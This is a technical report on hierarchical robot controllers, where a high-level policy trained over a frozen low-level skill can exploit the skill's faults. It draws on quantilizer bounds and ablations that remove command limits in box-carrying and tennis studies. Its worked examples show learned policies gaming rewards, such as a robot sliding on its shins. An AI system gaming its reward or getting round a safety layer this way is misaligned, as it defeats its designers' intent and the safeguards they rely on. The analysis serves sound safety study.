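# High-level policies that exploit flaws in learned low-level controllers

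## Managers, skills and the commands between them

Many robots and simulated characters run on two learned controllers. The upper controller uses information about the task (where the goal is, what stands in the way) to choose a command, such as a walking speed. The lower controller turns that command into joint movements. Engineers usually train the lower controller first, then keep it fixed while they train the upper one to score well on some task. If a command makes the lower controller stumble in a way that happens to score well, training may lead the upper controller to send that command.

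This report calls the upper controller the manager and the lower one the skill. Both are policies, rules that map what a robot senses to an action or to a probability for each possible action. In practice, each policy is a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The designers write a reward, a number that scores each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the network to maximize the return, favouring actions that led to more reward. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If the designers left gentleness out of the reward, a gentle policy and a rough one with the same return are equally good solutions.

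For example, a skill for a four-legged robot the size of a large dog reads the joint sensors, the tilt of the body and three numbers giving the desired forward, sideways and turning speeds. It then sets a target position for every joint, and repeats this process fifty times a second. In *Imitate and Repurpose*, Bohez, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2022) built a walking controller of this kind for ANYmal, a real quadruped. It followed speeds from a joystick and from a simple program that steered the robot around cones.

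### Training the skill first

Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016) described an early version of the design in *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers*. They simulated a swimming snake, a quadruped and a humanoid with 21 actuators. The skill received only what the body can sense of itself, such as joint angles and velocities, and never the position of a goal. They first trained it together with a provisional manager on an easy task with a reward at every step, such as moving to a nearby target. Then they discarded the provisional manager and froze the skill's weights, except, in some cases, those of a final layer that sets the amount of random noise in the movements. Finally, they trained a new manager for a harder task. The new manager's actions were commands to the skill, each made up of ten numbers and chosen every ten time steps.

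The harder tasks gave a reward only on success, such as when the quadruped got a ball into a goal. Networks that started from scratch failed at this, while the two-layer system learned to score, mostly because it explored better. Random motor signals make a body twitch on the spot, but random commands to a skill that can already walk make the robot wander, and it sometimes reaches a reward that way.

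The skill is a function a = S(s, c), where s is what the body senses, c is the command and a is the motor action. Once S stops changing, training the manager is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which c is the action and the environment consists of the robot, the floor and S. A slippery floor and a quirk of the skill affect this training in the same way, by predictably changing what follows a given command, so optimization can find faults that nobody was looking for.

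Some papers train the layers in a different order, which changes what one can conclude. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, train both layers at once. The manager commands a desired change in the body's state, and the skill earns reward for coming close to it. Because the same command produces different movements as the skill learns, they relabel old experience with the command most likely to produce the same movements from the current skill. Jain, Iscen and Caluwaerts (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, train both layers together on one curved path, then freeze the skill for reuse on another. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains a skill, then a manager over the frozen skill, and finally fine-tunes the skill with the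 manager frozen. That last stage changes the skill, so any earlier test of it was of a different network.

### What a command can express

Velocity commands are the simplest kind of command. *SWAP* (2026), a collision-avoidance system for humanoids, trains a walking skill on random speeds and then freezes it as a "fixed action space" for the planner above. *PAKE* (2026) adds the roll, pitch and height of the torso to the three speeds in the command. These commands let a manager control where the robot goes and roughly how it holds itself, but not where a foot lands. Anyone can read the numbers and check them against the training envelope, the range of commands and states covered in the skill's training.

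That envelope includes how commands change over time as well as their top speeds. *PAKE* draws a command at the start of each training episode and holds it fixed to the end. A manager that flipped the turning speed from left to right ten times a second would stay within every limit but still send a sequence that never occurred in the training of such a skill.

Body-pose commands let the manager specify more. In *HLO-AMP* (Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid picks up and carries boxes on a command of twelve numbers: the height of the base, its roll and pitch, three speeds, and the positions of both hands. The manager can thus command a crouch with a hand on either side of the box. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid maker Figure, describes a still larger command, in which one network sends targets for all the joints 200 times a second to a learned balance controller that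 runs 1,000 times a second. Commands with more numbers allow more combinations, and a combination may be unusual even if each part of it is ordinary, such as a deep forward tilt during a fast walk.

A manager can also choose from a list. In *Hierarchical Visuomotor Control of Humanoids*, Merel, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) cut recorded human movement into fragments of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, trained a policy to carry out each one, and had the manager pick the next fragment by number. They compared this with a skill that takes a single steering number once per stride. No item on a list can be out of range, so the manager can produce something new only through the order of its choices. Merel and colleagues did not train the fragments to follow one another, so an odd order can start a fragment from a posture that was not in its policy's training. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a manager both selects among walking,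 climbing onto a box and climbing off it, and sends steering commands to the selected policy.

A latent command is a vector in a learned space, with no fixed human meaning. Jain and colleagues specified no steering signal, only a reward for progress along the path, and found afterwards that different points in the space made their robot walk in different directions. Their best policy used commands of four numbers. In *VioLA* (2026), the command has 128, which go to frozen decoders for the body and the hands. Latent commands let a manager produce variations of movement that nobody has named, but an engineer reading a log of them cannot tell a sensible command from a strange one. Range checks don't help much either. In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues scaled each seven-number command to length one and drew the skill's training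 commands from the same sphere. Every command therefore passes a range check, and only its timing or the state in which it arrives can be unfamiliar.

Language is the most open-ended channel for commands. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the manager chooses the next subtask and writes it as a sentence. The skill, which determines how to do the subtask, is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and text into robot movements. Google DeepMind's current robots have a similar split. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans the steps and coordinates with a vision-language-action model to carry them out.

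Ordinary task sentences limit what a manager can tell a skill. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, point out that a manager may work out exactly where to grasp an object but be unable to use that information if the skill understands only "pick up the cup". They trained a skill to follow commands specifying simple motions, pixel coordinates and gripper paths as well, expanding 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands. A robot that fails to find an unfamiliar object by name may then succeed when given its coordinates. More expressive commands make the robot more capable, but they also enlarge the space in which a search can find faults. When commands are free text, nobody can define the limits of what the skill handles reliably.

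The rate of commands also matters. The manager in Jain and colleagues' system holds each command for 0.6 to 4.2 seconds, so it cannot switch rapidly. Stępień and colleagues run their manager at 10 Hz and its skill at 50 Hz, while *ALORE* (2026) uses 50 Hz and 200 Hz. In Sleiman and colleagues' system, both run at 50 Hz.

### The hope that the skill keeps the robot safe

A safety layer is a component that people rely on to keep the whole system safe whatever the component above it commands. A frozen skill looks like a natural candidate because it does one narrow job and its engineers have tested it at that job. Its weights no longer change, so the test results still apply after the manager has been trained. The manager might be a large and poorly understood network, but it can act only through a small network trained to walk.

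Some people state this hope much more strongly than others. *FALCON* (2025) says its trained walking controller "shields higher-level modules from the complexity of legged dynamics", a claim more about convenience than safety. *Catch & Carry* (2019) claims that a manager acting through the skill can only arrive at human-like movement. Bohez and colleagues write that a skill module restricts the search to mostly natural movements and "prevents undesirable solutions". Figure makes the strongest claim, that its balance controller "ensures every motion is executed smoothly, safely, and stably". Figure's main evidence is a set of demonstrations, the longest a four-minute dishwasher task, which cannot establish a claim about every motion.

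Stępień and colleagues trained some of their skills with a limit on the force of the feet against the ground, then trained managers whose reward depended only on how close a hand or foot came to a target. They conclude that constraining the skill alone is "enough". For one simulated humanoid, the time spent above the limit fell from 0.72% to 0.02%, a large effect given that the manager had no reward for being gentle. Falls in the same comparison rose from one in 4,096 episodes to fourteen, although they followed no clear trend across all the robots and methods. These figures come from the best of five training runs. The result seems good evidence that restraint can carry over to a new manager, but much weaker evidence about a manager that would earn more reward by breaking the limit.

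The three reasons for the hope each have a gap. A narrow skill can lack important information. The *SWAP* skill, by design, gets no information about obstacles, so it could walk a robot into a wall while keeping its balance. Tests cover only the conditions that someone thought of. ANYmal kept its balance when an obstacle trapped one of its feet, but it stopped moving because its training had included only smooth ground. Freezing a skill also preserves its faults. None of the three provides a formal guarantee, which would have to cover every command the manager can send.

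The survey *Physical AI* (2026) requires the manager's targets to stay within the skill's validated operating limits, and recommends that the system reject or replan any targets outside them. In the model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends low-level controllers for balance, force and collision-free motion, and separate safety mechanisms in the hardware.

### Exploitation, drift and attack

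A manager's commands can make a skill misbehave for at least three reasons. These call for different remedies, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

A manager exploits a skill when it gains or keeps reward through skill behaviour that the designers would call a fault. Suppose the four-legged robot earns reward for reaching a doorway quickly. During training, the manager happens to alternate rapidly between full left and full right turn commands, and the robot, under the skill's control, loses its footing and slides forward on its shins. Sliding is faster than walking, so the return goes up and training reinforces the pattern until the robot slides to every doorway.

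In drift, the manager sends commands outside the range on which the skill was trained, and task performance falls. For example, the same robot's skill might be trained only at forward speeds up to one metre per second, while its manager, trained in small rooms, sends a speed proportional to the distance left. In a long corridor, the manager sends four metres per second. That command is off-distribution, meaning improbable under the skill's training data, and the robot trips and arrives late or not at all. The manager gets no reward for this failure. Sleiman and colleagues confined their manager's commands to the range of the skill's training data to avoid this problem.

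An attack is a search whose stated objective is to make the skill fail. A tester might replace the manager with a network that earns reward each time the robot falls, limit its commands to permitted speeds, and train it until it finds a sequence of commands that topples the robot. The tester then knows that such a sequence exists, but not how often a manager with an ordinary task would send it.

The objective of the search is enough to identify an attack, but telling the other two cases apart requires measurement. Experimenters need to define a fault before training in physical terms, such as falls, foot slip or contact force. Otherwise, any odd-looking gait could be counted as a fault afterwards. They also need a baseline and a log of commands and states to compare with the skill's own training data, including how fast the commands change. Heess and colleagues fed their humanoid skill random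 commands and found that it usually walked for hundreds of steps, but that stronger commands made a fall more likely. That test had no task reward, so it shows that commands can be bad for a skill but is not evidence of exploitation or an attack. If a trained manager caused more faults than random commands of the same strength, that would suggest that training had selected for them.

The decisive test for exploitation is whether the return falls when the fault is removed. One can remove the fault by repairing the skill or blocking the commands that trigger it, then retrain the manager. If the skidding robot now scores lower, its manager had been exploiting the skid. If the return stays the same, the fault was incidental, and if it rises, the fault had been lowering the return. A manager that leaves the envelope and scores higher because of the skill's misbehaviour is also exploiting the skill,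 since drift requires the task to suffer.

In *ASE* (2022), a character animation paper, a manager over a pre-trained skill tended to make a simulated character jitter unnaturally when the manager's reward covered only the task. Giving a tenth of the reward's weight to natural-looking movement made the motion smoother. The jitter is a fault by the designers' standards, but it may have helped the character reach its goals, or it may simply have had no effect on a reward that ignored it. The smoother motion is compatible with both explanations. Comparing the task reward alone with and without the jitter would distinguish them.

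## Why searching over commands finds a skill's faults

### The manager's objective

A frozen skill is in effect part of the manager's environment, and a short substitution puts this into symbols. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that motor action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, and let r(s, a) be the reward. The state here includes the surroundings as well as the body, though the skill reads only the part it can sense. Replacing a with S(s, c) gives the manager's versions of both:

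P_S(s′ | s, c) = P(s′ | s, S(s, c)) and r_S(s, c) = r(s, S(s, c)).

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, make this substitution for a policy that turns random numbers into robot actions. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a manager μ to maximize its expected return:

J(μ) = E[r_S(s₀, c₀) + γ r_S(s₁, c₁) + γ² r_S(s₂, c₂) + …].

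A fault affects J only if it changes the reward or the states that follow, whether or not the skill's designers would call it a fault. Let Q(s, c) be the expected return from sending command c in state s and acting optimally afterward. An optimal manager maximizes J by sending the command with the highest Q, so it causes a fault in state s whenever some command that triggers the fault has a higher Q than every command that does not.

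Suppose the four-legged robot that slides on its shins earns one point per metre. It walks at 1 metre per second and slides at 1.3. If the designers deduct 0.2 points for each second of sliding, sliding still earns 1.1 points per second, compared with 1.0 for walking. Walking earns more only if the deduction exceeds 0.3, and the designers have to think of sliding before they can deduct points for it.

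*HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states the objective in its simplest form, which is to find the manager that maximizes the expected value of a yes-or-no test of task success, with the skill frozen. The manager is a program that a large language model writes and then edits. The model looks at video frames from a trial before proposing an edit, so it could notice an ugly or dangerous movement. But the rule for keeping an edit depends only on whether the success rate went up. The argument about J therefore applies to this kind of search as much as to training a neural network.

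Most rewards are more detailed than that. Sleiman and colleagues deduct points for foot slip, motors at their torque limit and contact forces above 6,000 newtons, among other things. Each term penalizes only one fault, and the contact term does not penalize a blow of 5,000 newtons. They also tested a single network with no skill beneath it, which had to learn the whole box-moving task by itself. It succeeded in 3.6% of episodes, by kicking the box along the floor to the goal. There was no skill to blame for the kicking, which counted as success because the test required only that the box end up close enough to the goal.

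### Average failures and the worst case

Engineers usually test a skill by sampling commands from the range it was trained on and counting failures. This estimates the average failure probability, p = E[f(s, c)], where f(s, c) is the probability that the skill fails in state s under command c. The worst case is the maximum of f over all state-command pairs. The average can be tiny even when the maximum is 1, and a manager's failure rate can lie anywhere between the two, depending on which pairs it visits.

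*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing only from bad apples. The hard search is more dangerous than a random pick only if rotten apples tend to score well on what the person is looking for. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes a related effect called Extremal Goodhart, in which aggressive optimization of a proxy for the real goal tends to end up where the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

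Training covers far more of the space of states and commands than testing does. Suppose that one state-command pair in 10,000 makes the skill fail. An engineer who runs 1,000 independent random trials will see at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the skill passes about nine times out of ten. Sleiman and colleagues train with 8,192 simulated robots that each receive 50 commands a second, for a total of 409,600 commands per simulated second. If these were random draws, about 41 of them would cause a failure every second. A full run of 30,000 updates, with 24 commands per robot in each, comes to about 5.9 billion commands, of which about 590,000 would cause a failure at the same rate.

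Real managers don't sample at random. Early in training their commands cluster around some starting value, so they may trigger a given fault far more or far less often than random sampling would. How they learn from the fault matters more. Each update in that set-up uses 196,608 commands, and at the random rate about 20 of them would trigger the fault. If the fault increases the reward, the algorithm makes the command that triggered it more likely in that state. Suppose the manager starts with a one-in-10,000 chance of sending that command, and each update raises the odds by 5%. The chance passes one half after 189 updates. Actual learning is messier, because a change made for one state also alters behaviour in others, and the effect of a single command is hard to pick out of a noisy return, but 189 is a small part of the 30,000 updates in training.

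*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with directed search on a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay standing. Random testing needs at least 1/ε episodes to give confidence that a failure rate is below ε, so a limit of one in a million takes at least a million episodes. Across five trained policies, the median number of episodes needed to find the first fall was about 110,000 with random starting poses and 33 with directed search.

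Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the same policy to predict which starting poses were dangerous. They then drew many random poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The search deliberately looked for falls, and it varied poses rather than commands, so it is not evidence that a manager with an ordinary task would find the same failures. But every pose came from the distribution that the random tests used, so the policy's weak points lay within the range that an engineer would have considered tested.

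### A bound that depends on the manager

If average performance is all that anyone has measured, a guarantee needs some limit on how far the manager can depart from the conditions of the measurement. Let D be the distribution over whole episodes when the finished skill runs on its training commands, and M the distribution when it runs on the manager's. An episode τ is the full sequence of states and commands, and F(τ) is 1 if it contains a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that M(τ) ≤ K · D(τ) for every τ, so that no episode is more than K times as likely under the manager as it was in training. Then

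failure rate under M = Σ M(τ)F(τ) ≤ K · Σ D(τ)F(τ) = K × failure rate under D.

For continuous states and commands, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. If the skill fails in one training episode in 10,000 and K is 5, its failure rate under the manager is at most one in 2,000. A tighter bound would require knowing more about the failures, since they might all occur where the manager's density is K times the training density.

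This is the reasoning behind quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of some trusted distribution instead of taking the best action. This keeps K at 1/q or less, so for the top 1%, K is at most 100. *Embedded Agency* objects that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from. For a robot skill, the commands on which engineers trained and tested it are at least an obvious candidate.

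An ordinary manager is not a quantilizer, and nothing in J limits K. *When to use quantilization* notes that the guarantee disappears if the optimizer can choose an action that the trusted distribution never produces. With continuous actions, it also disappears if the optimizer settles on a single action. For example, if training commands are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metres per second, a manager that always sends exactly 0.7 in a given state has an infinite density ratio to them, even though 0.7 is an ordinary speed.

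The same problem builds up more slowly when the manager keeps some randomness. Both distributions share the same robot, floor and skill, so the physics cancels out of M(τ)/D(τ). This leaves a product of one ratio per step, the probability that the manager sends that step's command divided by the probability that the training procedure sends it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that when statisticians use such products to estimate one policy's return from another policy's data, the variance may grow exponentially with the length of the episode, which is known as the "curse of horizon".

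The effect on the safety bound is just as bad. If the manager makes any command at most 10% more likely at each step than it was in training, a difference few engineers would notice in a log, K can reach 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, over 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 commands a second). With a base failure rate of one in 10,000, the bound passes 100% after 97 steps, which is less than two seconds. Holding K to 10 for the full ten seconds would require a per-step ratio below 1.005, which leaves the manager almost no room to do anything useful. The true failure rate may still be tiny, but the bound can't establish that.

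Comparing how often each state-command pair turns up, rather than how likely each whole episode is, avoids the product. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) uses this approach for the estimation problem, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it is enough if the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. For a skill, this means that if no pair turns up more than k times as often as in training, the expected number of failures per episode rises at most k-fold. If k is 1.1, the skill is expected to fail at most 10% more often, however long the episode.

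That bound is far better but hard to use. A 10% limit on the commands does not produce a 10% limit on the visits, because small changes in steering add up and take the robot to different places. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* calls estimating these visit ratios its key challenge, because the environment's transition probabilities are normally unavailable. The ratio is also infinite for any place the robot never went in training.

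### Three routes out of the training data

A manager can take a skill outside its training distribution by sending unusual commands, by sending ordinary commands in an unusual order, or by bringing the robot into unusual states. Checks on the command catch some unusual commands but mostly miss the other two cases.

Unusual commands include odd combinations of ordinary numbers as well as numbers that are too large. Sleiman and colleagues adapted three human demonstrations (carrying, picking up and placing) to ten boxes, which gave them 30 clips of box-handling data for their skill. Those clips trace a few paths through the twelve-dimensional space of commands, and the random noise added to the commands in training widened the paths somewhat. Limiting each number separately allows a much larger region, most of which is far from any path.

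Even the latent command with the highest probability density can be unusual. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that their frozen policy reproduces the demonstrated actions only if its random input follows the normal distribution used in training. If a command consists of 128 independent standard normal numbers, the density is highest when all of them are zero. But nearly every random draw has a length close to 11, so a skill would almost never receive a command near zero during training. A manager that always sent such a command would be using the skill off-distribution.

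An unusual sequence of commands can make a skill fail because of its timing, even when every command in it appeared in training. Suppose a robot's torso sways slightly after every turn command and takes half a second to swing back. A manager that reverses the turn every half second adds to the sway each time, until the robot tips over. Testing commands one at a time would never reveal this. Testing sequences is much harder, because ten possible commands give ten billion sequences of length ten. If the skill's training held one command fixed throughout each episode, every sequence with a change in it has probability zero under D, so K is infinite from the first change.

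Faults that arise in unusual states are the hardest to find by inspecting only the commands, because the commands can be ordinary. *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026) points out that a command may match the manager's target geometrically and still be physically infeasible, since the target does not encode fast changes in the robot's physical condition. For example, "turn left at half speed" is a poor command for a robot in mid-stumble, even though it is reasonable when all four feet are on the ground.

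In *Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning*, for example, Parascandolo, Buesing and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk to a target less than 1.5 metres away on open ground. The skill sensed only the ant's joints and the direction and distance of the target. They then put the ant in mazes of 21 by 21 cells, each four metres wide, with a planner that issued intermediate targets. Parascandolo and colleagues say that obstacles "will catastrophically confuse" the skill, which could not see them. A target two steps ahead is an ordinary command, but if a wall stands in between, the ant ends up pressed against it, which never happened in training.

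The planner therefore had to keep the ant away from walls, which required knowing which targets the skill could reach. A second network looked at the map and predicted the probability that the skill would get from one cell to another. The planner searched for the series of targets with the highest product of these probabilities. This search could fail in a new way, by finding errors in the predictions. Five safe legs at 95% each give a plan a score of 0.77. If the network wrongly gives 90% to a straight line through a wall, the planner chooses that route instead. A maze of that size has 194,481 ordered pairs of cells, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would leave about 19 such mistakes for the search to find. Parascandolo and colleagues warn that a planner is likely to exploit over-optimistic estimates and produce "delusional" plans.

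By the definitions used for managers and skills, though, a delusional plan counts as drift. The ant hits the wall, misses the goal and gets no reward, so the planner is exploiting its own forecast rather than the skill. In practice, the planner learned to avoid most of these failures. It succeeded about as often with the fragile walking skill as with a hard-coded skill that always reached an adjacent cell. A skill that fails badly near walls can still work well under a manager rewarded only for getting through the maze.

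*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in robot arms. Two layers that are each well trained can fail together because the planner issues commands that the controller cannot carry out. The paper's method retrains both layers on the episodes in which the task succeeded. This should reduce drift, since drift makes episodes fail. It does not protect against faults that help the task succeed, because episodes that succeed through a fault are also used for retraining.

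### When theory predicts no exploitation

This argument applies only if the skill has a fault that raises the manager's reward, the manager's commands can trigger that fault, and training finds it. It therefore does not imply that every manager exploits its skill.

A high-level policy has no incentive to exploit many of a skill's faults. In Sleiman and colleagues' system, the manager receives a bonus of 5 points for every step that the episode continues, which adds up to as much as 500 points with a discount of 0.99. The task reward is at most 10 points per step, so a fall that ended the episode would be worthwhile only if it brought an enormous gain first. The penalty for foot slip is much smaller. One foot sliding at 1 metre per second loses half a point, so a slide that raised the task reward by a tenth of its maximum would increase the total reward. Their reward reduces this incentive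 by passing speed towards the box through a function that levels off, so a robot would gain little by sliding faster than a brisk walk. A skill that is safe from exploitation under this reward could be vulnerable under one that kept rising with speed.

Other faults would increase the reward, but the manager cannot trigger them. Jain and colleagues' manager held each command for at least 0.6 seconds, so it could not have reversed a turn every half second, no matter how much reward that brought. Limiting the range of commands also puts some faults out of reach, and some designers add penalties that keep commands near the training data. Each of these measures blocks only some faults; a minimum hold time, for example, does not stop a manager from exploiting faults that involve walls.

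Finally, training may never find the fault. If only one pair in a trillion triggers it, 5.9 billion random commands would have about a 0.6% chance of including one. Training can also miss behavior that is much easier to find. Parascandolo and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learning manager over the same walking skill, with reward only for reaching the goal, and after 100 million episodes it solved about 10% of the mazes. Such a manager is unlikely to find an elaborate sequence of commands that exploits the skill. A rare fault is easier to find when near misses also earn reward, because training can then approach it in small steps, each earning slightly more than the last.

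## Experiments that remove the limits on a manager's commands

Many designers limit the commands that a manager can send to a skill. Some then run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. They remove the limit and train a new manager over the same frozen skill, which tests whether training finds the skill's faults in practice when the manager can send any command. If the manager exploits the skill, it should keep its score while the robot moves worse, but if it drifts, its score should fall.

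In one 2026 study, humanoid robots that had reliably moved boxes failed almost every time once the limits on the manager's commands were removed. In another study that year, humanoid robots playing tennis returned nearly as many balls without the limits but strained their joints much more.

### Clipping commands to the range of the data

The manager that Sleiman and colleagues built for carrying boxes outputs a vector a of twelve numbers. The system converts it into a command c for the skill:

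c = clip(c_nom + σ·a, c_min, c_max).

Here c_nom is the command for standing in place, and σ sets how far the manager explores around it. The limits c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest values of each number in the command, taken from the skill's training data. Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with that limit. For example, if the fastest walk in the data were 1 metre per second, the skill would receive a command of 4 metres per second as 1.

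The reward also penalizes requests beyond the limits, with a weight of 10, the same as the weight on the whole task reward. The ablation removed this penalty along with the clipping, a detail Sleiman and colleagues mention only in an appendix on how they score motion quality. The results therefore don't show how much the clipping and the penalty each contributed.

Every version was tested in 10,000 simulated environments. An episode lasted 20 seconds and counted as a success if the box ended up within half a metre of its goal.

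| Version | Success | Box lifted | Steps with a request outside the range | Motion index (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.7% | 91.7% | 15% | 1.00 |
| No clipping and no penalty | 15.5% | 17.1% | 100% | 2.65 |
| "w/o observation noise" | 3.0% | 38.6% | 45% | 2.05 |
| Skill trained without a box | 2.9% | 3.1% | 25% | 1.23 |
| Skill trained with random forces on the hands instead of a box | 6.7% | 27.0% | 24% | 1.27 |
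| No manager training from mid-pickup positions | 6.5% | 17.5% | 19% | 1.05 |

The fourth column gives the percentage of steps on which the manager's command is outside the range before clipping. In the full system this is 15%, but clipping brings those commands back into range before the skill receives them. Without clipping, the skill receives an out-of-range command on every step. The column doesn't measure how far outside the range the commands are, so 100% could mean a slight excess in one of the twelve numbers or values far outside the range in all twelve.

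The motion index averages six measures, including posture, jerkiness and joint effort, each divided by the full system's value. One of the six is the frequency of out-of-range requests, which rises by a factor of about 6.7 without clipping. The other five average about 1.85. The motion did get much worse, but a large part of the 2.65 comes from the out-of-range requests already reported in the fourth column.

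Nearly all the extra failures happened before the robot lifted the box. It lifted the box in only 17.1% of episodes. About nine in ten of those episodes succeeded, if the successes came from them, which is about the same proportion as in the full system.

This looks like drift, because the commands left the training envelope and the robot did worse at the task. However, Sleiman and colleagues give success rates for the ablation but not returns, and a manager could in principle fail at the task and still collect a fair amount of reward. During the lifting phase, a robot that presses both wrists against the box without raising it earns half the maximum task reward on each step, until a time limit ends the episode. Drift is still the more likely explanation, because the full system shows that lifting the box was possible and would have earned more.

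A manager can also reach a respectable success rate while behaving badly. Sleiman and colleagues trained the same kind of manager over two other skills, which had learned to follow commands from a large set of human walking and reaching movements. Neither skill's training included a box. The plainer one reached 50.3% success, with 65.7% on boxes under 4 kilograms and 19.7% on heavier ones. The other had trained with random forces on its hands and reached 77.1%, close to the full system. But it lost its grip at least once in 78.0% of episodes, compared with 26.8% for the full system. Its manager usually picked the box up again, so a test that checked only the box's final position would have missed most of the drops.

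### Noise in the skill's training

The row labelled "w/o observation noise" is harder to interpret because the paper never defines the label exactly. The system uses two kinds of noise. One disturbs readings such as joint angles to imitate imperfect sensors. The other disturbs the commands during the skill's training, by up to 10 centimetres in body height, 0.15 radians in tilt, 0.25 metres per second in speed and 5 centimetres in each hand position. A command is one of the skill's inputs, so "observation noise" could mean either kind or both.

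Command noise seems the more likely meaning. Sleiman and colleagues write that without command noise the manager "fails to reliably steer" the skill, and they explain this row similarly, as a breakdown between the two layers.

If that is right, the row shows that limiting commands is not always enough. The clipping apparently stayed in place, so every number in the commands was within its permitted range, yet the robot succeeded only 3.0% of the time, which is worse than the result with noise and no clipping. Clipping does not keep the manager on the few paths that the training clips trace, and those paths are even narrower without noise.

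An earlier study, *VisualMimic* by Yin, Ze and colleagues (2025), ran both ablations. They trained a humanoid skill to follow target positions for the body, head, hands and feet. They kept each number in the command within 1.64 standard deviations of its average during the skill's training. They also multiplied each number by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 while the skill was learning. They then trained managers in simulation to push or kick objects as far as possible in a minute.

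| Average distance moved | Pushing a box | Kicking a box | Kicking a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 152 m | 78 m | 189 m |
| No limit on commands | 68 m | 3 m | 12 m |
| No command noise in the skill's training | 2 m | 30 m | 136 m |

The limit mattered more for kicking, and the noise more for pushing. Yin and colleagues also plotted the return during training. Without the limit, it collapsed late in training on all three tasks. This is stronger evidence of drift than a success rate, because the manager was trained to maximize the return.

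For the box-pushing task, Yin and colleagues trained each version three times and report an average of 68 ± 118 metres for the manager without a limit. If 118 is the standard deviation across the three runs, one robot must have pushed the box about 204 metres while the other two hardly moved it, because a distance cannot be negative. By the same arithmetic, no run with the limit can have gone beyond about 195 metres. The best manager without a limit may therefore have beaten every manager with one, although its box also strayed about 33 metres sideways, compared with an average of 13. Yin and colleagues do not describe how that robot moved. It may have exploited a fault in the skill, or found a good way to push that the limit ruled out.

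### Keeping tennis commands near a learned prior

In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded five amateur players performing fragments of tennis, such as forehands and sideways shuffles. They used five hours of these recordings to train a skill that turns a latent command into joint movements. They also trained a prior, a network that takes the robot's current state s and outputs a normal distribution over the latent commands that are usual in that state, with a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for each number in the command.

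The manager's output a becomes a latent command z through the formula

z = μ(s) + λσ(s)·tanh(a).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so each part of the command stays within λ standard deviations of its usual value. Zhang and colleagues call this the latent action barrier. Unlike Sleiman and colleagues' fixed limits, these limits change with the robot's state, so a command that is normal in mid-swing can be out of bounds during a shuffle.

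In the ablation, the manager could add any offset to μ(s). Older systems worked in much the same way, including the one in *Universal Humanoid Motion Representations for Physics-Based Control* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024). In *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the manager also outputs an offset from the prior's mean.

A return counted as a success if the ball landed within 2.5 metres of its target. In the table, the first figure in each pair is with the barrier and the second is without it.

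| Condition | Success | Average miss | Joint acceleration | Joint torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehand | 96.52% → 93.12% | 1.32 → 2.17 m | 25.61 → 37.64 | 7.40 → 12.53 |
| Backhand | 82.10% → 76.96% | 1.89 → 2.21 m | 27.76 → 31.77 | 7.71 → 12.11 |
| Front of the court | 86.35% → 84.73% | 1.73 → 1.96 m | 25.51 → 30.59 | 7.47 → 10.94 |
| Back of the court | 89.80% → 87.44% | 1.55 → 2.05 m | 27.20 → 32.08 | 7.60 → 13.62 |

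Success fell by between 1.6 and 5.1 percentage points, while average torque rose by between 46% and 79%. The results cover 10,000 trials but don't include the variation across training runs, so chance in training could explain some of the smaller differences in success. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the differences in torque.

Zhang and colleagues say that the manager can "easily exploit" the latent space. They describe a manager that keeps switching between ways of running as it approaches the ball, and still returns it. Their reward did little to discourage this switching, because it gives 200 points for hitting the ball and its torque penalty has a weight of 0.00002. If the penalty applies to squared torque summed over the robot's 29 joints, a manager with no limits on its commands would lose about 9 points between balls.

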